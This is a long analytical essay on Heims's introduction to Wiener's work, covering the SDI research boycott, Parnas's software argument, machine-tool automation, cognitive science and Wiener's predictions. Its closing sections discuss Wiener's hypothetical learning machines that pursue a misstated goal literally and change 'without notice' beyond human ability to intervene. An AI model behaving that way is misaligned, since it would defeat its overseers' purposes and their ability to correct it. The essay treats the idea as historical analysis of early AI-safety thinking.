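The signers had various reasons, and some had little to do with Wiener's. At Princeton, where 42 of 56 senior physicists signed, the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson called the scheme "hare-brained nonsense" that would cost a great deal and achieve nothing, according to the news report *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. Anderson thought missile defence wouldn't work, whereas Wiener had refused to help with missiles because he thought they would. Physics Today quoted Sheldon Glashow of Harvard, who objected both that the scheme was a danger to peace and that it was "dumb and damned expensive".

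Heims's phrase is even harder to apply to the computer scientist David Parnas. In May 1985 the Pentagon invited him to join a panel on the programme's computing, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June and explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He wrote that his conclusions did not rest on political judgments and that he had never objected to defence work, which he had done for years.

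Parnas concluded that nobody could ever trust a missile-defence system, because its software could not be tested adequately. Bridge engineers can rely on a slightly heavier load bending a bridge only slightly more, but a tiny change in a program's input can produce a completely different result, and a large program has far too many possible states for anyone to check them all. Programmers make software reliable by using it, watching it fail and repairing it. Parnas recalls debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. For missile defence, the first realistic test would be the war itself, which would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. The programmers would also have to guess what the enemy's weapons and decoys would do, and which of their own computers would still be running.

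The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that other members thought he had acted too hastily, because the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them. In a letter defending the programme, John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further and accused the software critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause (McCarthy, 1985). An official study had estimated that missile defence would need 6 to 10 million instructions, while AT&T's telephone software had 50 million lines and, he wrote, had worked as soon as the company turned it on. He added that engineers could simulate attacks harsher than a real one.

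The telephone comparison is good evidence that people can write very large programs, but it doesn't answer Parnas's main point. Callers don't try to defeat the exchange as an attacker would try to defeat a missile shield, and a simulation contains only the tricks its designers have thought of. In January 1990 a small programming error disrupted AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours, and a similar failure in a missile shield would be catastrophic. Nobody ever put Parnas's argument to the final test, because the space-based system that Jacky describes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* was never built.

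Parnas does resemble Wiener in one way, since he gave up the work and then told the public why. He later called this a matter of professional responsibility. The pledge was public for the same reason. As the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out, anyone who only wanted to avoid the money could have done so without announcing it.

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, objected to that publicity. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, published in The Scientist, he argued that colleagues shouldn't press researchers to choose their work by whether a cause is just. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that governments already exert political pressure when they decide what to fund. That is true, but a graduate student in a department where most of the professors have signed may still find it hard to disagree. Wiener's letter is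 less open to Ruina's objection, because he asked other scientists only to make up their own minds.

None of this shows that Wiener's ideas caused the build-up. His predictor failed, and gunners brought down German flying bombs in 1944 with radar, new fuses and a simpler aiming device from Bell Laboratories. His mathematics did influence later methods of tracking aircraft and missiles. But thousands of engineers worked on radar, computers and automatic control during the war, and governments had their own reasons to pay for all three. If Wiener had worked only on pure mathematics, the Pentagon would almost certainly still have had C-cubed. Heims claims only that Wiener "and his fellow scientists and engineers" supplied the tools together, which is true. Wiener also foresaw the pairing of missiles with nuclear weapons. The 1980s are weaker evidence for his broader fear about power, since nuclear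 weapons had given a few people enormous power before anyone automated their command.

### The charge of political bias

McCarthy had criticized Heims before, in a review of the 1980 double biography (McCarthy, 1980). He wrote that Heims portrayed Wiener as moral and John von Neumann, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, as immoral. He complained of "loaded adjectives and other unfairness" and said that Heims often assumed what he had set out to prove. For example, he said that Heims gave no argument for his claim that Truman used the atomic bomb solely to intimidate the Soviet Union. He acknowledged that parts of the book were good.

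Politics might explain this, given McCarthy's letter on missile defence, but it is a less likely explanation for the physicist Rudolf Peierls's criticism. Peierls, who reviewed the biography in February 1982, said he was strongly opposed to von Neumann's views on many questions. In an exchange that The New York Review of Books printed that May, he objected to the "facile way" in which Heims jumped to conclusions about how a man's mathematics connects with his character and politics. Heims answered that separating thoughts from the thinker is naive, and that he meant connections like those between the facets of a face in a Cubist painting, not simple causes. The answer doesn't help much, because nobody can check a connection like that. Andersen, in *Their contrasting selves on opposite sides*, highly recommended the biography, though he found its "raised-consciousness" cloying.

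McCarthy and Peierls wrote about the biography years before the introduction existed, and much of what they said doesn't apply to the introduction. Von Neumann doesn't appear in it, so Heims can't be unfair to him there. Heims also says little about how Wiener's mathematics grew out of his personality.

The complaint about loaded adjectives does apply to the page on nuclear war. Heims calls the plans "mad schemes" and missile defence a fantasy, and he calls the people who refuse to work on the plans "principled". He says a proper critique would need a deep analysis of world politics, especially relations between the superpowers, but he condemns the plans without one. He gives only half a sentence to the Soviet military's own work on computers and automation. Many experts agreed with him about missile defence, but he doesn't give their reasons.

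### Galison and the enemy pilot

Heims also warns that if cybernetics is "shorn of Wiener's benign social philosophy", people can use what remains within a dehumanizing and even militaristic outlook. On this view, the danger comes from engineers who learned the techniques but ignored the ethics.

Galison's 1994 article gives a less comfortable account, in which the trouble began with Wiener. A gunner can't know what an enemy pilot intends and has only the aircraft's track to go on. Wiener therefore treated pilot and aircraft as a "black box", the engineers' term for a device studied through its behaviour, regardless of what is inside. It made no difference whether the aircraft rocked because of a gust, a bad wing or a nervous hand. The gunner also had delays and habits, so Wiener analysed him the same way. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and Rosenblueth defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that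 an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, without mentioning what anyone wants or feels. By 1950 Wiener and Rosenblueth were writing that humans, as objects of scientific enquiry, do not differ from machines.

If Galison is right, Wiener himself was treating people as machines before anyone stripped his philosophy from cybernetics, and he kept doing so after he turned against military work. Heims's remedy of putting Wiener's humane views back beside the science would then be too weak, because it would leave the science's concepts as they were. Readers would have to ask what each concept, starting with the definition of purpose, leaves out of a person. Heims partly recognizes this problem. He says that the metaphor of the automaton "invites thinking about humans as in effect machines", and he complains that cybernetics belittles subjective experience. But he still expects Wiener's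 philosophy to keep that habit of thought under control.

Galison supplies part of a good reply to his own argument when he notes that some of Wiener's collaborators used the same ideas to model the heart and disorders of the nerves. A doctor who treats a tremor as faulty feedback also ignores, for the moment, what the patient feels, but does so to help the patient. Feedback also had a peaceful history before the war, in steam-engine governors and in physiologists' accounts of how the body keeps its temperature steady. Galison answers that weapons could bring in a "cybernetic age" but mere governors and thermostats could not. This may well explain the prestige of cybernetics, but it doesn't show that its concepts are military.

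Galison says it would be wrong to see cybernetics as a set of beliefs that logic forces on anyone. He told Najafi that people can wear life jackets without endorsing the Nazis who developed them in concentration camps. He objects only to borrowing cybernetics, or the military's command systems, as though they had no connection with a way of organizing war. Heims could accept this warning about habits of thought by changing a few sentences.

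Two other scholars disagree about the purpose of Wiener's philosophy. Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, argues that Wiener imagined a rigid, oppressive machine as the opposite of the cybernetic one and attributed everything he disliked to it, so he never faced his own part in the harm. That seems unfair, since Wiener wrote of "the incidental contribution we are making to the concentration of power" and nearly gave up science over it.

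Mathieu Triclot, in a chapter of Hui's *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024), argues that Wiener drew his politics from his science. Wiener held, for example, that information is a poor commodity because, like order, it tends to decay. Triclot explains how Wiener came to his opinions, but he doesn't show that the mathematics requires them. Decay alone doesn't make something a poor commodity, since fish decays too and people sell it every day. Heims therefore still has reason to fear that people will accept Wiener's science and drop his politics. An engineer could accept every equation in Wiener's theory of prediction and go on building missiles, as the man who wrote to Wiener for a copy presumably did.

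## Automation at work, the computer model of the mind, and the warnings Heims left out

Heims wanted to know what automation had done to people in ordinary jobs. He thought the public had heard enough from promoters about what new machines could do. He preferred to ask how a machine affects people's lives and, more pointedly, "who reaps a benefit from it?"

In a 1946 *Fortune* article promoting automation, two young engineers, Brown and Leaver, proposed a factory run by computers, sensors and mechanical arms. They wrote that machines never feel hunger or fatigue and "never demand higher wages". They admitted that such factories might cause waves of unemployment, but expected them to make a working week of two or three days possible. Their proposal appears in David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), a history of automatic machine tools that is Heims's main evidence about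 automation at work.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools cut metal into parts. A lathe spins the metal against a blade, and a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across it. In the 1940s skilled machinists made most small batches by guiding the tool by hand, because an automatic machine built for a single part paid for itself only over a very long production run. Engineers wanted a machine that could work by itself and still switch easily from one part to another.

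General Electric tried record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on tape. Playing the tape made the machine repeat them. The recording included the machinist's judgment about when to slow down or take a lighter cut, without anyone having to put it into words.

Numerical control starts from a drawing instead. Someone works out the tool's path as a list of numbers, and motors follow the list while feedback corrects their position. Suppose a shop wants a disc with a radius of 90 mm, and the cutter has a radius of 10 mm. The centre of the cutter has to travel round a circle of radius *R* = 100 mm. The early controls moved the tool in straight lines, so the programmer had to replace the circle with short chords. A chord of length *s* strays from the circle by about

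*e* = *s*² / 8*R*

To keep the error within 0.01 mm, *s* can be at most √(8 × 100 × 0.01), or about 2.8 mm, so going round the disc once takes more than 220 lines. The programmer then had to turn all of this into binary code. A disc is one of the easiest shapes, and Noble says complex parts took weeks or longer.

Engineers at MIT, who developed numerical control with Air Force money, had expected programming to be fairly simple. When it wasn't, Douglas Ross and his colleagues created APT, a language in which the programmer describes the part and a computer calculates the cutting tool's path. Ross later recalled that his group "knew nothing about programming parts". APT needed the largest computers available, and its first programmers were all professional mathematicians. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer who had worked on the project, thought MIT had made the whole thing far too complicated.

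### Why managers chose numerical control

Noble disputes what he calls the "Darwinian" view of technology, which holds that whatever survives must have been best because engineers discard ideas that don't work, businessmen discard those that don't pay, and the market ruins businessmen who choose badly. He argues that numerical control never faced this test, because the Air Force paid for its development and then for many of the machines. A lecturer's outline of Noble's article *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts the military's spending on development alone at $62 million.

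He thinks managers also liked numerical control because office staff could make the tape. Record-playback still needed a machinist to make it, and General Electric had just been through the largest strike in its history. Modern Machine Shop, a trade magazine, has reprinted a promise from its July 1956 issue that a tape produced on "a planning desk in one city" could be copied by telephone and start production anywhere in the world, which would have appealed to a manager facing a strike.

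But the Air Force had a reason unrelated to strikes. It wanted curved aircraft parts that required moving a cutter along as many as five axes at once, which nobody can do well by hand. Noble also acknowledges that record-playback had technical shortcomings at first. His explanation is more plausible for firms that made simple plates and shafts, because the need for aircraft parts doesn't explain why they gave up the cheaper method. But some of them may just have bought what was on sale once the government had funded the rival system.

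Heims praises such studies if they avoid bias for or against technology. Noble wasn't against technology, but he was hardly neutral. He meant the book as a contribution to the labor movement, and he said MIT fired him for writing it. According to a memorial by the Society for the History of Technology, he described himself as a scholar, a journalist and an activist. He used detailed records and interviews to describe what the engineers did, but he had to rely more on interpretation to explain what managers wanted, so his politics matter more there.

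### What happened to the machinists

In the late 1960s, the sociologist Earl Lundgren found that planning and control in the larger shops had moved from the shop floor to the office. Heims calls the result deskilling, which means redesigning a job so that it needs less of the worker's skill and judgment.

Machining with numerical control still required skill. In one document, UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, expected the technology to create many highly skilled jobs. According to the document, a programmer has to understand cutting speed, tool life, vibration and depth of cut, all things an experienced machinist already knew. So the industry as a whole could need more skill than before while the machinists lost theirs. Asking who benefits, as Heims does, reveals this loss, which a count of skilled jobs would not show.

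B. Kuttner, who ran a company called Computer Tool and Die Systems, thought Noble had studied the wrong shops. In a December 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in "job shops", small firms that make parts to order, mostly with fewer than fifty employees. He said that machinists in these shops kept control of the work and also planned it. He said he had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He called the machinist's new role a promotion "from bee to architect", borrowing a comparison from Marx.

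James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, answered with a 1983 industry survey. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment, so Kuttner's figure for small firms can't be right. But those plants also had 60% of all machine tools. If numerical control had mainly suited large employers, they should have had a larger share of it than of machine tools overall.

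In a survey of American plants published in 1990, Maryellen Kelley asked who did the programming, which neither figure shows. She found that machine operators did at least some of it in most plants, and that small, simply organized firms gave workers the best chance to gain skills. Her findings support Kuttner's point about small shops and suggest that deskilling was one common outcome among several.

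Fallows also complained that Noble made automation seem almost inevitably oppressive, but Noble writes in his preface that technology "does not necessitate" anything and leaves people a range of choices. His best example is Norway, where workers' rights laws made managers consult employees about computer-controlled tools. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, machinists learned to edit the programs. Young's circle had dismissed the distinction between a technology and its use, but these machines were much the same as the American ones, which suggests that the distinction still has some merit.

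### The compulsive programmer

Heims takes his other example of damage from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum describes young men who sit at a computer for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, neglect their food and their appearance, and sleep on cots nearby. He compares them to compulsive gamblers and says they care less about solving any particular problem than about their power over the machine.

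A description like this can show that such people exist, but not how common they are or whether computers made them that way. Weizenbaum didn't count them, follow them for years, or compare them with another group. Some might otherwise have been just as obsessed with chess or amateur radio, and perhaps less employable. Heims treats the description as a report of "human damage", but we can't establish damage without some idea of how these men would have lived without the computer.

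The two examples aren't entirely independent either. Noble's acknowledgements thank Weizenbaum as one of the people who encouraged him early on.

### The mind as an information processor

Heims thinks computers also changed how psychologists understood people. If a machine can reason and act because of how its parts are organized, perhaps a mind is to a brain roughly what software is to a computer. He gives this idea some credit, since it lets a materialist talk about messages and organization as well as matter. But he complains that it has little room for what being alive feels like, except as information that helps an organism survive.

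Cognitive science, which studies thinking as the processing of information, grew partly out of the cybernetics discussions. An experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966 shows how its practitioners worked. People memorized between one and six digits, saw another digit, and pulled a lever to say whether it was in the list. For a list of *n* digits, their average response time was about

*T* = 397 + 38*n* milliseconds

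Each extra digit in the list added 38 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with every item in turn, even after finding a match. He made this surprising discovery about the mind without asking people to describe their experience.

Heims says that the field "entirely ignores" culture, society, history, experience and emotion, and so works with a "highly impoverished model" of a human being. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who sympathized with the field, had already admitted much of this in *The Mind's New Science* (1985). He wrote that cognitive scientists deliberately played down emotion, culture, history and context because including them at that stage would complicate the work too much. Heims's list is so similar that he may have had Gardner in mind.

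Gardner's defence works for memorized digits but badly for a jury or a marriage, where the omitted factors explain most of what happens. "Entirely" was also too strong by 1988. Gordon Bower had published experiments on how moods affect memory in 1981, and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had analysed the cultural knowledge people need to get through a meal in a restaurant. Heims could still object that a model of how sadness affects recall leaves out what sadness feels like.

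In a later collection of essays on Wiener's book, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker defends the central idea that information processing is enough to explain intelligence. He argues that intelligent machines vindicate this view, and he credits Wiener with explaining purpose through feedback. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence needs something more. But Heims's objection was mostly about experience, and even if a machine solved every problem we gave it, we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

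As an alternative, Heims recommends the psychologist James J. Gibson, who thought that laboratory studies had made perception look too much like guesswork. In Gibson's view, people and animals explore their surroundings, and the light reaching a moving eye already contains a great deal of usable information. David Lee, who built on Gibson's work, gave a neat example in 1976. When a driver approaches an obstacle at a steady speed, its image grows, and

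time to collision ≈ θ / (rate at which θ grows)

where θ is the angle the obstacle fills in the driver's view. An obstacle 2 metres wide and 40 metres away fills 0.05 radians. At 10 metres per second, the angle grows by 0.0125 radians per second, and the ratio is 4 seconds. The driver doesn't need to know the distance, the speed or the size of the obstacle.

Gibson's account puts the body and its surroundings back into psychology. But something in the driver still has to register the angle and its growth, and a cognitive scientist will call that information processing. Gibson also said little about history or grief, so he answers only part of Heims's complaint.

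### Votes and profits

Near the end, Heims asks how a capitalist democracy can reconcile the public interest and popular votes with corporate decisions about which engineering projects are profitable. He calls the conflict "unavoidable" and doesn't try to resolve it.

Heims's best source doesn't quite fit the question. An elected government paid for numerical control, and private firms joined in largely because of the subsidy. Americans never voted on milling machines, and few would have wanted to. A majority vote can also go against the public interest by ruining a minority's trade. Norway's solution was narrower and probably better, because the law gave a say to the people who had to work with the machines.

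### The unemployment that didn't come

Heims leaves out Wiener's most alarming prediction about work. In his ninth chapter, Wiener describes a car factory run by a computer, with photoelectric cells and gauges as its sense organs. He expected such tools to take ten to twenty years to come into wide use, or less than five if there was another major war. He predicted that they would cause so much unemployment that the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke" in comparison.

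Wiener argues that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labor has to accept its conditions. If a machine can do a job for a dollar an hour, no employer will pay a person five. He adds that industrialists would install the machines for quick profits and leave the public to deal with the consequences.

The premise is right, but it covers only the jobs machines can do. Displaced workers may find other work, and cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on something else. Wiener's conclusion follows if machines replace workers faster than they can change jobs, or if there are no other jobs left. Neither happened in the period he named. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, but its highest monthly rate between the war and Heims's introduction was 10.8%, in late 1982. Heims should have mentioned this failed prediction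 when he judged Wiener "on the whole prophetic", although Wiener's argument would be much stronger if machines could also do the jobs that displaced workers move into.

Wiener acted on this fear in 1949, when, according to Noble, he twice refused invitations from General Electric to lecture to its control engineers. By 1954 he was slightly more hopeful. He writes in the second edition that he had attended two big meetings with business managers, many of whom understood the social dangers, and that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". Wiener's own account therefore offers a reason for the milder edition, and it fits badly with Stahlman's theory that he had decided it was too late.

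### Wishes granted literally

Heims's question about who benefits assumes that somebody does. In his tenth chapter, Wiener considers machines that may give nobody what they want.

Wiener retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a magic paw for a hundred pounds (the sum in Jacobs is two hundred, which Wiener gives correctly in 1960). A man from the factory then brings him exactly that sum as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. Wiener says that a decision-making machine that can't learn will be just as literal-minded. He compares a machine that can learn to the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions we would have made.

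He uses chess to explain how this could happen. A designer can build in the rules as constraints, which the machine can't alter, or as preferences, which it can. If they are preferences and the machine learns, it may change "without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

Wiener applies the same warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, armies and corporations. A company that pursues only profit resembles the monkey's paw, since it may deliver the money and the dead son together. Heims could have used this passage from the book he was introducing for his closing question.

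In 1954 Wiener still thought that a governing machine was too crude to take control by itself, and that the danger came from people who would use it to control others. By the time of his 1960 article in *Science*, he had seen a program that learned to play checkers. Such a program gives each position a score, for example

score = *w*₁ × (pieces ahead) + *w*₂ × (mobility) + *w*₃ × (control of the board)

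and picks the move with the best score. It also goes back over earlier games and changes the weights *w* to fit the ones it won. Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours of this, the machine could beat the person who had programmed it. He took this as a refutation of the comforting idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put in.

He then separates two problems. One is a badly stated purpose. If the rules of a war game don't match what a country really wants, a machine trained on it may win on points even as the country is destroyed. The other is that people may be unable to step in, either because the machine is too fast or because they don't understand what it is doing. When both problems occur together, he says, we had better be sure we have given the machine our real purpose and not "a colorful imitation of it".

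His example of a bottle factory is less frightening. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, learns six months too late that he should have stopped, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles. Most owners would notice the surplus sooner, but the example shows why better feedback on output is no cure. A control system that corrects every shortfall in output will only add to the surplus faster. The owner would need a second feedback loop that uses the amount of unsold stock to revise the goal itself.

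Heims mentions the article in a sentence, saying that Wiener "provoked" a gathering of scientists with it. He also borrows a phrase from it without naming the source, writing that Wiener urged engineers to practise "the imaginative forward glance" and assess an invention even before making it known. In the article, Wiener does tell scientists to use their full imagination, but he calls such a glance difficult and "only limitedly achievable", so he was less confident about the results than Heims makes him sound.

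### Wiener in 2019 and 2025

Some later admirers have paid more attention to these warnings. Lloyd (2019), in *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (also titled *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*), discusses neither the warning about unemployment nor the one about wishes. Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computers, praises Wiener for seeing that complex systems run on information and feedback, but calls the wider applications of cybernetics to society "an almost unequivocal failure".

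Lloyd is right that Wiener didn't foresee how much computing power would grow, but he exaggerates the error. He says Wiener expected computer prices to fall only to tens of thousands of dollars, but Wiener thought a small factory computer might cost a few thousand. Lloyd also excuses Wiener by saying the transistor didn't exist yet, but Bell Laboratories had built one in December 1947.

Lloyd concludes from Wiener's mistakes that we should be sceptical of a "singularity", in which technology outruns human abilities. This is odd, because Wiener's biggest mistake was to expect too little of computers. Lloyd makes the same kind of mistake when he writes that robots still can't tie their own shoes and that educating computers is as slow as educating teenagers. A Google DeepMind robot tied a shoelace in 2024, and the remark about education is also out of date.

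HarperCollins published an anniversary edition of Wiener's book in September 2025, with a new introduction by Brian Christian, who writes about computer science. The publisher's description connects the book with artificial intelligence throughout, and quotes Christian calling Wiener the "progenitor of contemporary AI-safety discourse". An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, quotes Wiener on the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, and notes how strongly they overlap with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

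The 1960 article makes Christian's phrase easy to defend. But the publisher goes too far in saying that Wiener ended his 1950 book with the warning that "the hour is very late". The first edition ends with the attack on American inquisitors that Heims reprinted, and in the second edition a whole chapter follows the warning. Heims emphasizes Wiener's criticism of the people who own the machines, while HarperCollins emphasizes his prophecies about the machines themselves. Wiener was concerned with both, and he thought a corporation could go wrong in the same way as a computer.

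*We Need To Come Back From The Future*, an essay wary of recruiting Wiener for this cause, raises the harder problem that people at one moment, with one social consensus, may be unable to state human purposes once and for all. Wiener's answer, as Noble reports it, was to keep the purpose open to revision, with constant feedback that lets a person stop the process, think again and change the wish. The family in Jacobs's story manages this once, when the father uses his last wish to send away what the second had brought to the door.
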